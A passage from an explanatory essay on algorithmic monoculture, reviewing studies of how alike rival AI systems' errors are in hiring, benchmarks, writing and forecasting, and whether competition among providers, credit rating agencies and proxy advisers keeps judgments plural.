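Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research. Their reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, an assumption they think also roughly fits college admissions and lending. It does not fit film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor, or disability benefits, because anyone who scores fifteen points qualifies. The injured warehouse worker is therefore not competing with other claimants. If a shared system wrongly gives her nine points, nobody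 else receives benefits in her place, and one more person is wrongly refused.

Her appeal shows why independence can matter more in public administration than in hiring. Suppose the benefits office and the tribunal each get 10 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases, so the tribunal would correct nine out of ten of the office's mistakes if everyone appealed. If their errors correlate at ρ, the proportion of cases in which both are wrong is

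0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

At ρ = 0.6, the office and the tribunal would both be wrong in 6.4 per cent of cases, so the tribunal would correct only 36 per cent of the office's mistakes. It would be as accurate as before but much less useful to the people who need it. The models of hiring leave this problem out because the firm that chooses second is filling its own vacancy and does not review its rival's decision.

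Separate deciders can do harm when a person needs only one of them to agree. If each of five doctors has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly prescribing a dangerous drug, a patient who visits them all has a 41 per cent chance of getting it. Sharing a system would protect this patient, though sharing the patient's records might also work.

Market pressure is also weaker in the public sector. A firm can profit from hiring good people its rivals have overlooked, but a court gains no customers by deciding more accurately than other courts. Judges may care about accuracy for its own sake, but the guarantee that losses from monoculture are limited assumes that deciders notice better advice and benefit from using it.

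All of these models also assume there is a right answer, such as the values of 2, 1 and 0 in the hiring example. An asylum seeker either was tortured or was not, but officials may never find out, so they can't easily test whether a pooled system judges such claims better than separate caseworkers do. Pooling doesn't settle disputes about fairness either, such as how severely to punish a crime, because averaging the views of judges who apply different principles would produce a sentence that none of them could justify.

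Disagreement between courts can also reveal that a question is difficult. The United States Supreme Court often takes a case because federal appeals courts have interpreted the same law differently. If those courts all used one model for legal research, and it favoured a particular line of precedent, they might agree more often, and the Supreme Court would have less reason to examine the question. Their agreement would look like evidence that the law was clear, even if it resulted from using the same model.

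The argument about exploration applies well to science, since any number of laboratories can pursue the same idea and journals let outsiders compare the results. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage exploration. Only one company can patent a given compound, so drug companies that shared an algorithm would have reason not to all pursue the compound it ranks highest. Scientists who want to be first with a discovery have a similar reason to work on neglected ideas, but they need funding. If every funder ranked proposals with the same system, a neglected idea with a low score might never be funded, even if funders supported as many projects as before.

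## How alike the judgments of rival systems are

The value of having rival systems depends on how alike their judgments are. Researchers have studied this using hiring records, exam questions, CVs, chatbot answers and forecasts, and have found a good deal of similarity. They disagree about how much of it comes from the systems and how much from the questions.

### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions concerns a single supplier, pymetrics, which screened job applicants for 156 employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

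Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of its current staff in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. On average, 58 per cent of applicants scored above 0.5, which earned them a recommendation. The others had little chance of a human reading their application, because the average job attracted 2,404 applications.

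Employers usually had different models, but 42 models served more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got the same score from both. Even different models used the same information about an applicant, because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues first checked whether the models disadvantaged particular racial groups. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, provided the gap is statistically significant. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics passed easily, recommending 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. But combined figures can hide disparities within individual jobs. A vendor that recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses could still have equal totals for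 men and women. The researchers therefore tested each position separately, using the applicants who had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that failed the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

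Failing this test is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The figures also don't show that separate systems would have been fairer. In an earlier experiment, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7 per cent of positions. They used a different test, so comparing their figure with the 10.6 per cent for pymetrics doesn't show which method of hiring was worse.

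The records also show that people were rejected by every position they applied to more often than they would have been if each decision had been independent. Among those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none, as were 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the overall average, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Positions differed in how selective they were, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from the positions people had chosen. The actual rate of universal rejection was higher than this baseline too, for every number of applications they examined.

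The 4 per cent figure represents only about 21 people, because 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10 per cent figure is more reliable, since it represents about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to four. Neither figure shows how many of these people the models misjudged. Four accurate, independent judges would also reject someone poorly suited to all four jobs, and the researchers had no separate information on how good the applicants were.

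To see whether universal rejection was specific to a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues examined the experiment with fictitious applications. Every company rejected about as many of the same applicants as they would have if their decisions were independent. This is weaker evidence of a vendor effect than it seems, because Kline and his co-authors had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that might lead separate employers to reject the same real people. The excess of universal rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore come partly from the applicants and partly from the shared system.

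A simulation helps to show how much the models differed. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through almost all its models, which would be impossible with human recruiters. Of the 939 people with usable results, none was rejected by all 495 models, and the least successful was still recommended by 52, though a recommendation only moves an applicant on to a human recruiter. Because no one applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the jobs they had actually applied for. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

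Pymetrics did not shut anyone out of every job, but each extra application improved an applicant's chances less than they would expect. The effect was also limited because 84 per cent of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position. It could be larger if one company screened for most of the employers in a field.

### When rival models make the same mistakes

An employer worried about this could choose another vendor, but whether that would help depends on how alike rival companies' models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One is run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both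 got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs of models were almost identical. When a Google model and one sold by Writer, a different company, both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, so a customer who compared their answers would have caught almost none of these errors. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

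Models from the same company agreed more, but accuracy had a larger effect. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues estimated that this figure was about 74 per cent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, while coming from the same company added only two percentage points. A hospital that bought the best model from each of two companies might therefore get less variety than one that bought two models of average accuracy from the same company.

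Part of this has innocent explanations. Accurate models answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining errors may fall on questions with one very tempting wrong answer. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the method will count their agreement as a shared error.

These percentages can't be used as the correlation ρ in the formula for independent judges, because ρ depends on whether two judges err on the same cases, whereas Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 per cent of questions and their misses are unrelated. Both will miss 4 per cent of questions, and ρ is 0 even if they always give the same wrong answer to those. If two other models miss exactly the same questions but choose at random among three wrong answers, ρ is 1 even though they agree on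 only a third of those questions, as chance predicts. When a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, two systems that are both wrong always agree.

For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues estimated something closer to ρ. Twenty models rated how well each of 60 CVs matched each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two average models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65, which would make ten such models equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But a human rating that was too harsh would make every model appear too generous at once, so the true correlation could be considerably lower.

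The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and shortlisted the top quarter of the CVs for the same job. About 20 per cent of applicants made no firm's shortlist. If each firm had independently shortlisted a random quarter, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75 per cent. Using many models prevented most, but far from all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Again, some of the applicants nobody shortlisted may have been wrong for the job.

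The results changed when each of 30 firms could hire only one person from 60 applicants. Because the number of jobs was now fixed, similar judgments could not leave more people without one, as Hedden and Raghavan argue of monocultures in general. When all firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job in that case, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random. The firms hired the best people when each used one of the companies' latest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this similarity.

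Similar errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

### Shared faults or hard questions

Two students who each score 80 per cent in an exam will make some of the same mistakes even if they have never met, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each student answers 95 per cent of the easier half correctly and 65 per cent of the harder half. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong on 6.25 per cent of the questions. Someone who knew only their overall scores would expect 4 per cent, and might take the difference as a sign of copying.

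Jo, Garg and Raghavan applied this reasoning to the leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the unexpected agreement between models, and some pairs then agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models were independent, because the researchers could tell which questions were hard only by seeing which ones the models got wrong. If every model in a sample has the same fault, the questions it affects will look hard and the fault will go unnoticed, so a monoculture is hardest to detect when it is nearly complete. OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but their resemblance became visible as the researchers added other companies' models. They got the same result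 with programs that predicted people's incomes, 40 of which used the same technique.

Analysts can also explain away too much agreement. Jo and colleagues proved that any pattern of agreement can be made to look like independence if the baseline includes enough hidden factors. They recommend stating the reasons for choosing a baseline, repeating the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigating any differences. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work. The results were clearer on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups. These groups did not correspond to accuracy or to strength in particular subjects, but they did seem to reflect the models' developers and model families. Some of the similarity probably comes from shared origins.

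Two systems may get the same case wrong because they share a fault or because the case is hard. The reason makes little difference to the person whose case it is, since a second opinion is worth less either way. In the exam example, when one student gets a question wrong, the other has a 31 per cent chance of getting it wrong too, compared with 20 per cent if all questions were equally hard. But the reason matters a great deal to the institution that has to fix the problem. Buying from another company may help if the models share a fault, but if the case is hard, the institution may do better to get more evidence, such as another scan.

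Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, also looked for the opposite problem, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one an institution happens to use. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The results fit neither extreme well. The models were measurably alike, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the instructions produced some variety even within one model.

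Their finding conflicts less with Kim and colleagues' simulation than it appears to. Each firm in the simulation rejected three-quarters of the applicants, so an applicant was much more likely to be rejected by every firm than in a task where most people pass. How many people similar systems all reject depends on how many each system is supposed to reject.

Cohen and colleagues point out that many equally accurate models may exist for a task, giving conflicting predictions about the same individuals, but that standard training often fails to produce this diversity unless developers aim for it. Two institutions that want their systems to differ may therefore have to ask for this explicitly.

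### A river and a weaver

Much of what institutions ask language models to write has no single correct version. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on people's requests to a chatbot, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between different models' responses was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster of responses was about a weaver.

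Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of these responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and collected new ones from 15 more recent models. They found that the two clusters were mostly a product of plotting complicated data in two dimensions. When they used a language model to label what each response compared time to, 90 per cent of the original responses mentioned a river and only 3 per cent involved weaving. The newer models mentioned a river in 80 per cent of responses and used many other images in the rest. This refutes the description of two clusters, but most responses still used the same image. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

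Their objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of responses to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.11. But two metaphors about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles an introduction to an invented religion. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, which makes the original averages of 0.71 to 0.82 much less striking than they seemed. Some similarity remained unexplained, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

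Nobody in this dispute knows how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a random group of people might make the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

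The two groups also disagreed about how to make models' responses more varied. Jiang and colleagues had tried a setting meant to vary the models' word choices, found that the responses stayed alike, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the setting had never been shown to increase variety, and tested five new wordings of the request instead. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Better instructions clearly changed the style of the responses, but there was less evidence that they changed the ideas. In a more cautiously worded version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that such methods are part of the solution and present training as another part.

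An asylum office would have to check rival models' summaries against the interview to learn whether the models would leave out the same fact. A similarity score would not show this, because two summaries can share nearly every sentence and score very high although only one of them mentions that the applicant was tortured.

### Have the errors spread to people?

Institutions would lose more independence if people who consult similar models also came to make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first had GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. Removing questions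 whose answers the models had probably learned in training made almost no difference.

By the formula for independent judges, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But shared faults are only one possible cause of the correlation. If two people independently give a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin will land heads, their errors will be identical, although neither has made a mistake. Forecasts of real events also contain some of this unavoidable error.

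More accurate forecasts were possible, since Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. However, the users could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background. The three models may have failed together partly because they all lacked the same information. If so, giving them access to news could help more than adding a fourth model.

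Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users' forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but also towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for this, users had moved an estimated 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models' predictions, with an uncertainty range from 2.7 per cent away from them to 7.3 per cent towards them. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

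Spiro's test was also early and demanding. It compared each question's first new forecast after 1 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, with the predictions of models released later. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters, who have less reason than most people to copy a chatbot. The result therefore gives little guidance about a tired doctor or an overworked benefits officer in 2026.

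Spiro suggests that the models may have learned their biases from people. The pattern of users' errors across five subject areas correlated with the models' pattern at 0.87 before ChatGPT and at −0.28 afterwards. Five subject areas are too few to support much of a conclusion, and only 60 questions came from the later period. If Spiro is right, an institution that replaced its staff with a model would make an old human error more uniform, because the staff had varied in how strongly they shared it, but it might not introduce many new errors.

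### Testing the decisions that institutions make

Most of the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The newest, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were writing metaphors. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, more accurate models will be more alike in their remaining errors. That would not necessarily leave people worse off, as some invented figures show:

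| | Weaker pair of systems | Stronger pair of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cases each system gets wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cases both get wrong | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| Chance that one is wrong if the other is | 44% | 71.5% |

The stronger systems are much more alike than the weaker ones, but they fail together less than half as often. Most patients would be better off with them. But if one of them misdiagnoses a patient, that patient has less to gain from consulting the other and would find it harder to persuade anyone that both were wrong.

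Exam questions are convenient for comparing hundreds of models because the answers are already known. In medicine, a biopsy or the course of an illness sometimes shows what was wrong with the patient. Courts and asylum offices may never find out whether a decision was correct. Researchers could still give the same files to several systems and several experienced officials, and see whether the systems disagree with one another less than the officials do. Although this would not show who was right, it could show whether replacing the officials would remove disagreements that now lead someone to look at a case again.

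Tests of whether a system agrees with officials would have to include contested cases. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each chatbot response in a set, then compared the average ratings with those given by several kinds of model. The models' ratings matched people's less closely where people disagreed with one another. A system that agrees with officials on a thousand routine claims may therefore match their judgments poorly on claims that officials would dispute among themselves.

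A health service could do this work itself, without waiting for academics. Before buying two diagnostic products so that one can check the other, it could run both on old cases with known outcomes and count the cancers that both missed. It cannot calculate that number from the suppliers' separate accuracy figures.

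## Whether competition between providers keeps judgments plural

A health service can test two diagnostic products against each other only if more than one company sells them. Competition between those companies might lower prices and push each of them to fit its product to what the service wants. It might also give the service a second judgment that does not repeat the first one's mistakes. But two companies that resell the same language model can compete on price and fit without offering that second judgment.

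### Biased advisers whose biases cancel

The best formal argument for competition comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a user can get good advice from several AI providers when none of them shares her goals. In its example, a doctor consults models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants to sell its own drug.

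Suppose three drugs would help a patient by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each company values a sale of its own drug at an extra 0.3.

| | Value to the doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Value to company C | Companies' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

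Every company likes its own drug best. But for each drug, the average of the companies' values is exactly 0.1 above the doctor's, so ranking the drugs by that average gives the same order as her own ranking.

The general condition is that the user's goals lie in, or close to, the convex hull of the providers' goals, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

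|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The number ε is the largest remaining gap between the user's goals and the best mix of the providers' goals. In the drug example, each weight is one third, c is −0.1, and ε is 0.

The doctor does not need to know the weights. Each company first fixes how its model will converse, as companies do when they train and release a model. The doctor learns how the models behave, consults them and chooses a treatment. Collina and colleagues studied the Nash equilibria of this game, in which no company could do better by changing only its own model. They proved that in these equilibria the doctor does at most 2ε worse than she would with a provider that shared her goals perfectly, as long as such a provider could lead her to the best treatment.

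To prove this, suppose one company switched to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would release. The doctor would follow its advice, and the result would be the same whichever company had switched. In equilibrium no company would gain by switching, so each does at least as well now as it would after the switch. The same is true of any weighted average of their interests, and one such average matches the doctor's interests to within ε. She is therefore at most 2ε worse off now than she would be after the switch, because the match can be off by ε both before and after.

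This works only if the companies take account of each other. In another of the paper's examples, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge hears from a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. Their interests add up exactly to the judge's. But if each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would already convict based on the odds. The defence lawyer passes off half of the guilty as innocent, which is just few enough for the judge to acquit everyone she calls innocent. A third of all verdicts are then wrong. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would have a reason to reveal more.

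The theorem guarantees the doctor good advice, but not necessarily independent advice. All the companies in the model have the same information about the patient, and the benchmark is what a perfectly aligned provider could do with that information. If the scan they all rely on is misleading, that provider would be misled too. In one equilibrium, every company reveals all it knows, so the doctor hears the same answer from each. In another version of the result, she tests all the models and then uses only the best, with the same 2ε guarantee. Competition can therefore serve her well while making the providers identical or leaving her with a single adviser.

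### A bias that every provider shares

The drug companies' biases cancelled out because each sale helped only one company. Suppose instead that each company also gains 0.1 from any prescription, even a rival's, because people who are used to taking drugs buy more of them later. Now add a patient for whom rest is worth 0.65 and drug A is worth 0.6. Rest is worth 0.65 to every company, but drug A is worth 0.7 to companies B and C and 1.0 to company A, so none of them has any reason to recommend rest.

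If every provider overvalues one option relative to another by at least 0.1, every weighted average of their valuations does too, and ε cannot be below 0.05. Adding more companies with the same interest would not lower this limit. AI companies could easily share such an interest, since all of them may gain if doctors consult software more often than they need to.

Collina and colleagues also consider providers that try to match the user's goals and miss at random. They assume that the misses are independent and average out to zero, so that a simple average of enough providers comes close to the user's goals. The number of providers that guarantees this is

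k > (ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With ten possible actions, ten possible states, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 415 providers. Fewer might do, because the formula allows for the worst case and uses equal weights. But there are only a handful of leading model developers, and the evidence that rival models make related errors counts against the assumption of independence. If they all learned the same mistaken idea of what doctors want, averaging would preserve it.

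The paper's experiments test whether a good mix exists. In one, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt standing in for a human user, then under 100 rewordings of it standing in for imperfect providers. The best weighted mix of the 100 had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single rewording. In a similar test against people's real film ratings, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent. A simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single stand-in provider, so the weights matter. A hundred rewordings given to one model are a poor substitute for rival companies. Another experiment compared nine language models with people's answers to opinion surveys, and again a mix usually fitted each person better than any single model.

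They then computed equilibria for small invented markets and one built from film ratings, with up to six providers. In these markets, which were simple enough to solve, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better. Much of the gain often came from adding a second provider. The results don't show whether real companies behave this way, because the model assumes that users understand every product and draw correct conclusions from the information it provides.

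### Many users, one model

Real providers serve customers who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to this case. Suppose providers can give each user a different version of the model, and something like the original condition holds for each user separately. Then every user gets nearly the advice that a perfectly aligned provider would give using the information all providers share. If providers must give everyone the same version, this guarantee can fail.

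In their counterexample, two providers know a fact that two users need. Using simple numbers for illustration, the first provider gains 0.25 if the first user acts correctly on the fact and 0.75 if the second user gives up for lack of it. The second provider gains the same amounts with the users swapped. If each provider has to offer everyone the same version, telling one user means telling both, so a provider would get 0.25 for sharing the fact and 0.75 for staying silent. Both providers therefore stay silent, and both users give up. With separate versions, each provider would inform the user it wanted to help, and both users would learn the fact.

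A new customer can also make a shared model worse for existing customers, because the provider may start withholding information to influence the newcomer. Personalised versions avoid this. A shared model can still serve everybody under a stricter condition, which is that the providers' goals are mixtures of their users' goals and, in the simplest case, that each provider can reveal everything it knows.

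Collina and colleagues tested these conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Adding models improved the fit for some groups more than others. When they divided people by ideology, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match. Across the different groupings, the hardest groups to match had errors 5 to 20 per cent above the average. These errors are averaged over many questions, but the theorems depend on the worst case, so the guarantees would be weaker than the figures suggest.

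Personalisation makes outside scrutiny harder. A journalist who tested her own version of a model would learn little about the one a benefits office was using.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have sold judgments in a concentrated market for decades. They grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Investors bought the early ratings, but since about 1970 the agencies have mostly charged the borrowers they grade.

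Governments made those grades hard to ignore. In 1936 a US regulator banned banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade, the line between safer and riskier debt. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rules in 1975, it accepted only those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). An investor who distrusted the agencies still had to use their ratings to satisfy the regulator.

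Having three major credit rating agencies did not prevent the failures of 2008. The official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the agencies for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds. It found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that grade. The agencies were separate companies with their own analysts, but all three had underestimated the effect of a nationwide fall in house prices.

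The failure did little to reduce their market share. Carrier Management puts the largest agencies' share of all ratings at 98.8 per cent at the end of 2007 and 96.5 per cent five years later. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020), which summarised an SEC report, S&P had 49.5 per cent and Moody's 32.3 per cent at the end of 2018, and together with Fitch they still had more than 95 per cent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,700, the same as a market of 2.7 equal-sized firms.

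Many politicians and regulators thought more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare industries where S&P and Moody's faced more competition with those where they faced less.

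Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

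Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew. They suggest two other explanations. An agency guards its reputation to protect future profits, so it has less reason to do so when a rival is going to take some of them. Borrowers can also shop around for the agency that treats them best.

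The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link with higher ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The effect may also depend on the entrant. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. Little of this evidence suggests that competition reliably improves ratings, though it does not show that competition always corrupts them.

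People in the industry understood the incentives. In 2007, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). Borrowers want high grades, and investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded.

How customers combine judgments also matters. Until July 2005, an important bond index run by Lehman Brothers used the lower of a bond's ratings from S&P and Moody's, so a bond counted as junk if either agency rated it junk. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. This made it easier for a bond to count as investment grade, because Fitch's rating could now decide the matter when S&P and Moody's disagreed.

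After the crisis, Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but state insurance regulators still use them to decide how much capital insurers must hold. Some of these ratings are private, seen only by the borrower and a few investors. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) describes them as critical to the capital calculation. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that ratings of private loans might be "systemically" inflated, according to a Financial Times headline listed in *ESMA public response annex* (2026).

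Smaller agencies have won business in some areas. The SEC (2025) found that A.M. Best had the most ratings outstanding for insurers, and that two other small agencies held meaningful shares in asset-backed securities. But buyers' own rules can keep newcomers out. An Open Banker opinion piece notes that CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only the three big agencies in several of its investment programmes. Regulators can also keep newcomers out, sometimes for good reason. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones (2026), a smaller rival, for ratings of asset-backed and government securities. Checking quality before admitting new agencies tends to protect the established ones, but admitting everybody gives borrowers more agencies to shop among.

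### Advice to shareholders

A large pension fund can own shares in thousands of companies, each of which holds votes on directors, executive pay and other matters. Proxy advisers study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Investors pay for this advice, whereas borrowers pay for most credit ratings, so proxy advisers have less reason than rating agencies to favour the companies they judge. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90 per cent of the US market, according to an executive order President Trump issued in December 2025.

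Regulation also helped create this demand. In 2003 the SEC required investment managers who vote on behalf of clients to have policies for voting in the clients' interest. It added that a manager with a conflict of interest could show good faith by following an independent adviser's recommendations. Buying advice therefore gave managers some legal protection as well as information.

Some investors follow the advice almost automatically. In a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the law professor Paul Rose counted 114 institutions that voted in lockstep with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. Agreement alone doesn't prove deference, because most proposals are uncontroversial and a fund may choose the adviser whose views it already shares. Malenko and Shen offered stronger evidence in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). ISS examined executive pay more closely at companies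 whose results fell below a cutoff, so the researchers compared similar companies just above and just below it. They estimated that a negative ISS recommendation reduced shareholders' support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, gave investors an alternative to ISS, and the two often disagree. But a fund that votes as either firm recommends is still following that firm's judgment instead of its own, so competition between them has at most split one bloc of votes into two.

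The market changed quickly in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that by 2027 it would stop issuing a single house recommendation and instead help clients vote according to their own policies. In the December executive order, the president told the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and asked the competition authorities to look into the industry. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which managed more than $7 trillion, said it would stop using proxy advisers for its US votes. It planned to use its own AI tool, Proxy IQ, to analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to its portfolio managers.

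A large investor with its own tool could add an independent judgment. JPMorgan can decide what its tool looks for, which gives it more control than subscribers to an adviser's standard recommendations had. But if dozens of investors build their own tools on the same few language models, they might replace two visible advisers with a consensus that nobody can see. Companies could at least read ISS's published guidelines and argue with them.

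### When the models agree on the first day

A simulated freight market suggests how such a consensus might form and what could break it up. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability. Each agent ranked three companies and got the first one with room for its load.

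With OpenAI's model, one haulier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. There were no earlier choices for the agents to copy. The other companies' models picked the same favourite when given the same set of hauliers.

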